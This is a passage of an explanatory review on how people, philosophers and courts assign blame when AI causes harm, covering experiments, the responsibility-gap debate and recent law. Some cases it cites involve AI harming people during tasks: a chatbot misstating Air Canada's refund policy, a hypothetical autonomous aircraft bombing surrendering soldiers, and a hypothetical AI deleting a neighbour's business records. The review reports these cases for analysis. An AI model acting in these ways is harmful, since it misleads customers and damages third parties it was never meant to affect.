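|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Participants took about 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. They also gave themselves a smaller share than they gave another employee in the same position, consistent with a self-serving bias. This gap was 8.5 points with an AI partner and 9.8 with a human one, so the bias was no larger when the partner was an AI.

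The slider divided a fixed total, so participants who thought an AI could not really be responsible for anything had to give the human a larger share. The results therefore show that people assign an AI a smaller share than they assign a colleague. They don't show that working with an AI makes people blame themselves more.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seemed to make independent decisions. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points assigned to the human. Perceived mind did not explain the effect in the fourth study. Participants may see an AI employee as tightly constrained by its instructions, whatever they think of its mental capacities. However, the autonomy and responsibility questions both used sliders that divided a total between the two members, and this shared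 format could have strengthened the link between the two measures.

The two sets of studies also differ in what the human had done. Dong and Bocian's participants knew what they had supposedly chosen and could cite an AI's approval, whereas the bank employees had no specific act to excuse. An AI may be more useful as an excuse for a known choice than as something to blame when nobody knows who made the mistake.

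There is little evidence that people generally use AI assistants as scapegoats. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, but gave active assistants more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, the reverse of how people would treat a scapegoat. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, had 31 students play a treasure-hunt game with an app and then told them at random that they had won or lost. The students did not significantly blame the app for losing, though such a small sample could have missed even a large effect.

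### What overseers feel responsible for

Most of these participants only imagined working with an AI. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) gave 274 people a simulated oversight task and then asked how responsible they felt. Participants watched ten videos in which an autonomous delivery drone reached a critical situation, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do or to reject every option.

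The screen always showed six actions, but a support system greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or only one action available. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the last round every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to causing it and had known less about it. But participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove unsafe options without reducing an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

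The last round complicates that conclusion. No available action could have saved the drone, yet people who had several options felt more responsible than those who had one. An unused manual mode has a similar effect, except that here the operators were judging themselves. How responsible people feel may depend on whether they seemed to have a choice rather than on whether it could have changed the result.

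Another possible explanation is that participants with more options felt more responsible because they had caused more crashes in earlier rounds. Those with one available action made better decisions in the first nine rounds than each of the other groups, which did not differ from one another. The questionnaire referred to "the crash of the drone" without specifying a round. A test in which all groups had the same record before the final round would distinguish between these explanations.

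The study found no change in how responsible participants held the developer. The abstract also reports no change for the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. So it is unclear whether the responsibility that restricted overseers no longer felt shifted to the AI or disappeared.

### When does human control make blame fairer?

Blaming the person in control is fair when they could have used that control to change the outcome. To do so, they need accurate information, enough time, the authority to intervene and enough practice to do it well. The pilots of Flight 447 had the authority, but the stall warning was misleading and they had gotten little practice in their work. The Therac-25 technicians did not have the information they needed.

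People can also deserve blame for an earlier choice, even if they could do nothing at the last moment. Others can reasonably criticise a driver for selecting an aggressive mode, or an employee for setting a machine a goal that invites cheating. Keeping a record of such choices would make it harder for people to avoid blame by pointing to the machine.

When a system hands over control too late, or leaves its supervisor only one option, the supervisor has little real control and is mostly there to take the blame. Observers are poor at recognising this. They blame drivers even when they know those drivers were less able to respond, and they count a manual mode as human control even when nobody had time to use it. Operators' own feelings are also unreliable, since people can feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

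A judge who uses a risk score in a bail decision can fairly take much of the blame for a wrongful detention if the judge can see what the score is based on, has time to read the file and is free to disagree. If the judge has two minutes for each case and no way to check the score, requiring the judge's signature shifts blame to the judge but does little to prevent the mistake.

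## Do these patterns leave a responsibility gap?

A judge who cannot check a risk score may deserve little blame for a mistake it leads to. If the court that adopted the scoring program and the company that built it also deserve little blame, perhaps nobody deserves much. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that an AI has caused harm but it seems inappropriate to hold anyone responsible.

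The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). In one example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own way of walking. It finds that galloping saves battery power, and as it gallops around an apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

### The argument in five steps

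Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. A machine that learns can cause harm that its makers, owners and users could neither control nor foresee.
3. So there are harms for which no human is responsible.
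4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias defends the first three steps. Normally, people who operate a machine according to its manual accept responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. But no manual can predict exactly what a machine will do once it changes its own behavior. Some systems learn by trial and error while in use, so their errors are part of how they work and not simply defects. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour.

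Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He compares blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their grown children do. He also argues that the more freely a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a shell, unlike the aircraft, does not choose its target.

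Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Child soldiers are a partial comparison, since they make decisions that their commanders do not control but understand too little to be fully responsible. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. This conclusion is about future weapons, as Sparrow thought those of 2007 were still much like other long-range weapons.

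Sparrow's test for responsibility differs from the one most people seem to apply. His test requires the capacity to suffer, which is a form of experience, whereas the path model of blame requires only agency. People could therefore blame a weapon that plans well but feels nothing, even though it is not a fitting target by Sparrow's standard.

The second step of the argument is the most doubtful, because it is unclear how precisely people must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. They cannot tell which patients will get a false alarm, but they know that some will. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a particular machine will work. But we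 rarely demand so much foresight from people. Someone who speeds through a village and hits a pedestrian is responsible, even though they did not know they would hit anyone.

If knowing the general risk is enough for responsibility, many of the supposed gaps disappear. A company selling a robot that experiments with its own gait can foresee that the robot might run into a child. A gap is still possible when nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, or when the risk was known but reasonable to take.

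### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that several problems have been debated as one. They distinguish four gaps by the kind of responsibility that is missing.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
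| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI helped to make |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not say why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not part of the job |

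Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on culpability, as do most experiments on blame. Closing the culpability gap may leave the other gaps open. For example, a hospital could hold its doctors responsible for every AI-assisted diagnosis without making them better able to explain those diagnoses.

These gaps can also arise without machines that learn. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no one seems clearly at fault. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI worsens this problem by adding contributors and making decisions harder to explain. They therefore reject the view that the culpability gap is entirely new, and think better design could reduce it.

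### Can people close the gap?

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people remain answerable for choosing to use the machine. Sparrow says armed forces favour this answer for the weapons they already have. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) describes a version from scholars, in which people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it.

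In the robot dog case, this reply works well against a manufacturer that released the robot without checking how it behaved around children. It works less well against parents who reasonably believed that a toy on sale was safe. If the manufacturer also took every reasonable precaution, its choice to sell the robot was not wrong, and it is hard to see why an unlucky result should make it wrong.

According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, by Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that supervisors sometimes share responsibility for harm done by the AI they supervise, just as they can for harm done by human subordinates. Parents who saw the robot galloping near their child and did nothing would share responsibility for the injury. But if it galloped for the first time on the day of the accident, they had no chance to step in. Sharing responsibility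 is also limited when a large team builds a robot, because each member's part may be too small to justify blame in proportion to the harm.

People could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), considers a similar rule for companies, under which senior managers would know in advance that they must answer for their robots. This rule would encourage caution and be fairer than one invented after an accident.

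Danaher also warns that such rules can be too harsh. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

If an executive had agreed in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robot dog did, the child's family would have someone to demand an explanation and payment from. But agreeing to answer for a harm does not make someone guilty of it, just as an insurer that pays for a house fire is not guilty of starting it. Accepting responsibility in advance can therefore provide accountability and compensation more easily than it can establish culpability.

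### Is a gap always bad?

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may create culpability gaps but argue that these gaps are not necessarily a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their argument with the example of a bridge that collapses although its builders took all reasonable precautions, so nobody is culpable and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept a culpability gap for AI if using the AI lowers the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible.

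On this view, the child's injury could be an accident if the manufacturer had made the robot as safe as possible and it posed less risk than, say, a real dog. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about the right standard for a learning system. That disagreement is a good reason to develop such standards, but it does not show that every blameless accident is a moral problem. Matthias also accepts that some accidents are blameless. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

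Perhaps, then, the robot dog case leaves no troubling gap. Either someone was careless and deserves blame, or everyone took reasonable care and the injury was bad luck. The bombing of surrendering soldiers is harder to dismiss as carelessness or bad luck because it looks like a deliberate killing rather than a malfunction. Sparrow believes the soldiers' families are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened.

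The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign and how much "robust intuitions" suggest that someone should bear. By this definition, whether a harm leaves a gap or is merely an accident depends partly on whether people strongly feel that someone must be responsible. The experiments can inform the philosophical debate by showing how common and stable that feeling is, but they can't show whether it is right.

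### The retribution gap

Danaher focuses on the retribution gap, which exists when people want to punish a wrongdoer for a harm but nobody is a fitting target. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation. Insurance funds can pay victims, and so can companies under strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, but these payments don't give people a culpable wrongdoer to punish.

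The argument relies on evidence that people are retributivists, meaning they punish wrongdoers because they think the wrongdoers deserve it. People in all known societies punish, and in experiments they do so even when it leaves them worse off. They sometimes say they favour deterrence, but the punishments they choose tend to match what the wrongdoer seems to deserve.

A committed retributivist could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher agrees that no such injustice occurs, but thinks the unmet desire to punish could still do damage. People might punish an innocent programmer, or lose trust in a legal system that punishes no one. Danaher also thinks opponents of retribution could use such cases to argue for a system that aims to reduce harm.

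People might instead satisfy the desire by punishing the machine. Danaher's example is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a tree branch. Danaher objects that we would only be tricking ourselves into believing we had found a guilty party. Companies would also have a reason to design robots that attract blame, since this could protect the companies.

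Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that retributive intuitions cannot justify punishment when a robot causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Kraaijeveld compares these intuitions to implicit biases and thinks people should take responsibility for them. This answers whether we should punish someone in such cases, but the social risks remain if people act on their retributive intuitions anyway.

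### Do people want to punish an AI?

Lima and colleagues tested whether people want to punish machines and whether they think it would do any good. They assigned 3,315 US residents to read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. Before reading, those assigned to a machine said whether punishing it would reform it, deter future offences or achieve retribution. They also said whether such machines should be allowed to own assets, which they would need to pay compensation, and to have physical independence, without which criminal punishment is hard to imagine.

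On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for humans. Participants saw the machines as only slightly aware of what they had done (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans). The other questions used a scale from -2 to 2.

| Question about AI programs and robots | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Would punishment reform them? | 0.55 |
| Would it deter them from future offences? | -0.75 |
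| Would it achieve retribution? | -0.89 |
| Should they have physical independence? | -0.55 |
| Should they own assets? | -0.96 |

Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish AI even though they doubt that punishment would work and oppose the changes that would make it possible. This contradiction is probably smaller than it looks from the averages. Ratings for punishing the machines varied so widely that many participants must have chosen the top or bottom of the scale. Those who wanted more punishment also tended to believe more in deterrence (a correlation of 0.34) and retribution (0.28), so the people who wanted to punish AI were partly different from those who doubted punishment. But these correlations are modest, so many participants could still have held both views.

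In the published study, participants who believed more strongly that punishment would reform the machine did not want to punish it any more than others did (the correlation was -0.02). This does not support the researchers' suggestion, in the 2020 preprint, that people may mainly want to reform the machine. They suggested this because reform was the only purpose participants thought punishment could serve.

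A better explanation may be that people act on an impulse they do not endorse on reflection. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

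Ungless and colleagues warn that the legal response to harm from AI could leave a "satisfaction gap" if it does not give victims the punishment they want. Punishing a developer may not satisfy someone who is angry at the machine, and people may not see deleting a program as punishment. This is mostly conjecture, since few researchers have asked people about punishing AI and it is unclear which responses would satisfy them.

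### Sparrow's case in three countries

Kneer and Christen based an experiment on Sparrow's bombing scenario, comparing a human pilot with an AI one. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The 307 participants rated the moral responsibility of both the general and the pilot. The table gives the differences between the human-pilot and AI-pilot versions in standard deviations.

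| Country | AI pilot, compared with human pilot | General who sent the AI, compared with general who sent the human |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 less responsible | 0.58 more responsible |
| Japan | 0.80 less responsible | 0.70 more responsible |
| Germany | 1.22 less responsible | 0.73 more responsible |

The pattern was the same in all three countries, and the differences in effect size between them could be due to chance. The average for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. People seem to assign about as much responsibility overall when a machine commits the crime as when a human does, but they place more of it on the commander.

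The paper's discussion says at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with an AI, but the results for the two generals show the opposite. People did assign less responsibility to the general who sent the AI than to a human pilot who dropped the bomb, but the two had different roles.

Kneer and Christen take their results as support for Danaher's claim that people look for someone to blame. The support is indirect, because they asked participants about responsibility, not punishment. The results fit somewhat better with the view that people are answerable for deploying a machine. Participants thought the general was more responsible if he sent an AI to make its own decisions, whereas Sparrow thinks the AI's autonomy makes it less fair to blame him.

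Lima and colleagues found that when the machine was fully autonomous, participants held a supervisor less responsible but held the manufacturer and the other parties more responsible. So people do not seem to think that a machine's autonomy makes every other party less responsible.

### Why public blame does not settle the philosophical question

People's willingness to blame an AI does not close the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, because blaming a machine can be a mistake even when many people do it. Seeing a mind in a system is not evidence that the system has the capacities responsibility requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but need not have intentions or moral responsibility.

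Some theories of responsibility give people's reactions a larger role. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate over AI repeats an older dispute about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being someone others can rightly resent, then people's reactions to machines are relevant. But a survey finding that people resent a machine doesn't show that their resentment is justified.

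The developers in the bank-hacking stories had either tested too little or released an AI they knew was dangerous, so they deserved blame on almost any theory. The fact that people kept blaming them therefore doesn't close the gap either. Testing the public's views on the gap would require a story about a developer who took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the harm. If people still blamed that developer, they might be rejecting the argument for a gap, or they might be blaming someone unfairly. Observers also blame drivers who had no time to react, so blame is poor evidence that someone had control.

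Punishment is no better as evidence. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier and colleagues used it to measure blame, but they acknowledge that people can punish without regard for morality.

### When a practical gap opens

Misplaced blame can leave a wrongdoer unaccountable even when philosophers would agree on who is at fault. Suppose the maker of the robot dog knew it had run into children during testing and sold it anyway. There is no philosophical gap, because the company is culpable. But if the family, the press and other customers all blame a robot that went wild, perhaps nobody will demand an explanation from the company, and it can keep selling the dog. This would be a practical gap, in which someone deserves blame but nobody holds them to account.

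The two gaps can exist separately. If the company had done nothing wrong and the public forced it to dismiss an engineer anyway, someone would have been punished, but a philosophical gap would remain because the engineer was not a fitting target of blame. Kneer and Christen therefore argue that misplaced blame should worry both people who believe in gaps, because the public may blame someone innocent, and people who deny them, because the public may excuse someone guilty.

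Evidence that a practical gap already exists is limited. Experiments have not clearly shown that people blame developers or companies less when an AI seems to have a mind. The best support is Feier and colleagues' finding that delegating to a machine helped people avoid punishment. Companies may also try to create a gap deliberately. Ungless and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", in which people or companies use an algorithm to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. Nobody has yet established when the public accepts this excuse.

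A practical gap could also grow as people get used to harm from AI. If victims repeatedly learn that nobody was at fault, they may stop expecting anyone to answer for such harm. Kneer and Christen warn that this adjustment could go too far, so that people no longer want to punish even those who used an AI recklessly.

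## How do courts and lawmakers handle blame that people put on an AI?

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot make it pay for anything. If a juror thinks a chatbot deserves 15% of the fault for a loss, that 15% has to fall on a person or a company, or on the victim, who then receives less compensation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal took the airline's argument to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that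 the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, which would have shifted some of the blame to Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this too, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, so the decision stands, but it does not bind other courts.

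### What mock jurors did

A tribunal member must give reasons for a decision, while jurors usually give only their conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore studied how mock jurors redistribute an AI's blame, in an experiment published in November 2026. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four invented cases. In each case, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI called GenAIZ and the company that developed and deployed it.

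| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses a recording to extort money from her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel, and GenAIZ later reproduces passages for strangers | 39.6% |
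| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second phase, they learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned how their percentages would translate into money and divided the fault again.

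Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. One participant gave it 2% of the fault, and two answers gave it all of it. As the table shows, participants blamed the AI more often in the last two cases, where its output or actions had contributed to the loss. In the first two, there was no evidence that GenAIZ had caused the harm. In one, the scammer may have used a recording made with other software, and in the other, the victim's doctor testified that the diet was safe.

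### Where the AI's share went

At first, three participants each assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, each redistributed its 15% differently. The dollar amounts below apply if the court deducts the victim's share of the fault and each defendant pays only for its own share.

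| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Compensation if both defendants can pay | Compensation if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first juror assigned the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer, just as courts hold an employer responsible for an employee's fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for all 64%.

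The second juror kept the remaining parties' shares in proportion. Those shares added up to 85% without the AI, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100%. The deployer's share, for example, rises from 40% to about 47%. American courts often do something similar when a party at fault is bankrupt. In a 1983 California case, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault were responsible for 20% and 80% of the damages.

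The third juror followed neither approach. Both would have raised the deployer's share, but it fell from 40% to 30%, while the victim's more than doubled. The victim was assigned 15 more percentage points of fault than under the first approach and about 13 more than under the second. The user was assigned 10 more and about 4 more, respectively. The victim would therefore lose $15,000 in compensation relative to the first approach, or about $13,000 relative to the second, and considerably more if the user could not pay.

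Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", meaning that blame placed on the AI passes to the victim or the user. They measured it against both benchmarks, ignoring very small changes. Under the benchmark where the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Under the one where the remaining parties should keep the same proportions of blame relative to each other, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The second count excludes two answers that put all the blame on the AI, because the other parties had no shares to compare.

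The higher figure depends on a legal view that many jurors may not share. By that standard, the second juror leaked blame too, although it is natural to rescale the shares when one of the options is removed. The 27% is better evidence that people actively shift blame toward victims and users. In 13 of those 95 answers, about one in seven, the victim's share rose by more than rescaling would explain.

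Even the lower figure may overstate the problem. Everyone lost the option of blaming the AI, so no comparison group answered the same question twice. Some people would probably have changed their percentages even if the question had stayed the same. Also, about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the first two cases, in which the deployer had not caused the loss. Jurors who gave the AI's share to someone else in those cases may have been correcting a mistake.

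### The weak link with perceived mind

People who saw more mind in AI did not blame it much more. The correlation with blame was 0.12 for perceived agency and 0.11 for perceived experience, and neither differed reliably from zero. The margins of error rule out a correlation above about 0.26 between either rating and blame.

But these ratings were of everyday AI systems, and someone may think that ChatGPT plans nothing and still see initiative in GenAIZ, which decided by itself which files to delete. Each dimension also had only two questions. Answers to the two agency questions, about planning and self-control, were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect), and unreliable measures make real correlations look weaker. So many experience ratings were zero that there was little variation to correlate with anything. The study also did not report whether perceived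 mind affected where the blame went after the AI was removed.

Jurors' views of what each party had done were more informative. Jurors generally assigned more fault to parties that had both a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so than to parties that lacked either, as the path model of blame predicts.

### Who pays when someone cannot?

How much a victim loses through leakage depends on how each American state turns fault into compensation. Most states reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, at least up to a limit. In some states, a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Maryland and a few other places still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault ends the claim, so a juror who moves even one point of the AI's blame to an otherwise faultless victim leaves that victim with no compensation.

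Leakage to the user matters when the user is poor, because under proportionate liability, the rule used in the table above, the victim cannot collect the user's share from anyone else. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault, and that defendant can try to recover from the others what it paid beyond its own share. In the third juror's case, this rule would let the victim collect $75,000 from the deployer even if the user had nothing.

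Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. One objection is that jurors who feel sorry for a victim could find a rich company 1% at fault so that it has to pay for everything. The third phase of the experiment tested this by telling some participants about a rule with a fault threshold for full liability, and others only about rules without one.

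Few participants moved a party's share of fault across the threshold after learning about it. This happened in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among people who did not know about the threshold. Participants who made this change tended to give a new reason and not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the deployer would have to cover the user's share too. This participant assumed that the company had told the user the manuscript would be safe, which the case description had not said.

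The estimated effect of the proposed rule itself was 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. Across all four rules combined, learning about a threshold made a finding that favoured the victim 3.9 points more likely, which was just statistically significant. Jurors might therefore occasionally distort their findings to help the victim, perhaps more often with a real victim in front of them. The proposal also does not address blame that shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers, because the victim's share of the blame is deducted from the award before anyone has to pay.

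### California's ban on blaming the AI

Lawmakers have begun to limit what companies can say about their AI in court. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law has been in force since January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents it as a guardrail that will keep working as the technology changes.

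Under the ban, a plaintiff still has to prove a claim under existing law, so a company is not automatically liable when its AI causes harm. Defendants can also still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A company that could not have predicted what a learning system would do may therefore still avoid liability for negligence. Philosophers use a similar argument about unpredictability to argue for a responsibility gap.

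Defendants can also present evidence that someone else was at fault. In the manuscript case, the company could not tell a Californian jury that GenAIZ had memorised the novel by itself, but it could point out that the author had emailed a copy that anyone could download and that the editor had uploaded it without asking. The mock jurors shifted some of the blame to both of them. The law also restricts only what defendants argue, and the mock jurors blamed the AI without hearing any arguments from a company.

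### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets victims claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer therefore does not automatically escape liability for what its product learns later.

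The directive treats blame that shifts to a third party differently from blame that shifts to the victim. If a defective product and a third party, such as a careless user, together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. But if the victim was also at fault, a court may reduce the award or refuse it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable.

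Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which may be hard with a system that even experts struggle to explain. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that it is likely, the court must presume it, though the company can try to disprove it. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some harms for which nobody is to blame will therefore go uncompensated unless a country sets up a fund for them, which the directive allows.

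The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. The author who lost a book deal and the shop owner who lost business records could not claim under it. Of the losses in the four mock cases, only the kidney injury is clearly a kind of harm it covers, and the AI's diet plan did not cause that injury. National law on negligence and contracts would still govern many disputes about AI.

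### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) directly addresses how fault is divided, but only in discrimination cases. It covers automated systems that influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If someone proves unlawful discrimination, the court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed, with no share assigned to the AI. Using an automated system does not excuse breaking the law.

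Suppose a hiring program illegally screens out older applicants. If the developer marketed it for that kind of hiring, both the developer and the employer can be liable. If the employer used it for something the developer never intended, the developer is not liable under this rule. A contract between them cannot shift one company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other, so a powerful developer cannot push all the cost onto its customers.

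The act lets courts assign part of the fault to a rejected applicant only if existing law already allows it, which leaves less room to blame victims. But it protects applicants less well when a defendant goes bankrupt, because it creates no new joint and several liability. An applicant may therefore be unable to collect a bankrupt developer's share of the damages from the employer.

### The verdict against Tesla

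In the best-known American verdict on a partly automated machine, the jury divided fault but did not have the option of blaming the software. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

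In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

If $42.6 million is 33% of the compensation, the full amount was about $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs could not collect the remaining $86 million or so from Tesla, and few individual drivers could pay anything close to that. Joint and several liability is meant to solve this problem.

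The verdict put more responsibility on the driver than on the manufacturer, as participants did in the experiments on partly automated cars. But McGee was hardly a moral crumple zone, because the jury also punished the company. The car's apparent autonomy may even have counted against Tesla. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* suggested that juries might blame designers more when companies market their systems as the start of an autonomous future. It described a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

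The verdict doesn't show how much blame the jurors privately placed on Autopilot, or whether they passed that blame to Tesla or to McGee. The plaintiffs focused on Tesla's choices, arguing that the car should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored them with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports the company, arguing that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The appeal was still pending when the Chamber last updated its page on the case, in July 2026.

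Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. Whatever the argument's merits under Florida law, McGee's larger share of the fault does not by itself show that Tesla behaved well, because the percentages had to total 100 and so only compare the two. Jurors judged Tesla's own conduct separately when they awarded punitive damages, and they could consistently think that McGee was mostly at fault and that Tesla deserved severe punishment.

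## When do people regard an AI's moral decisions as legitimate?

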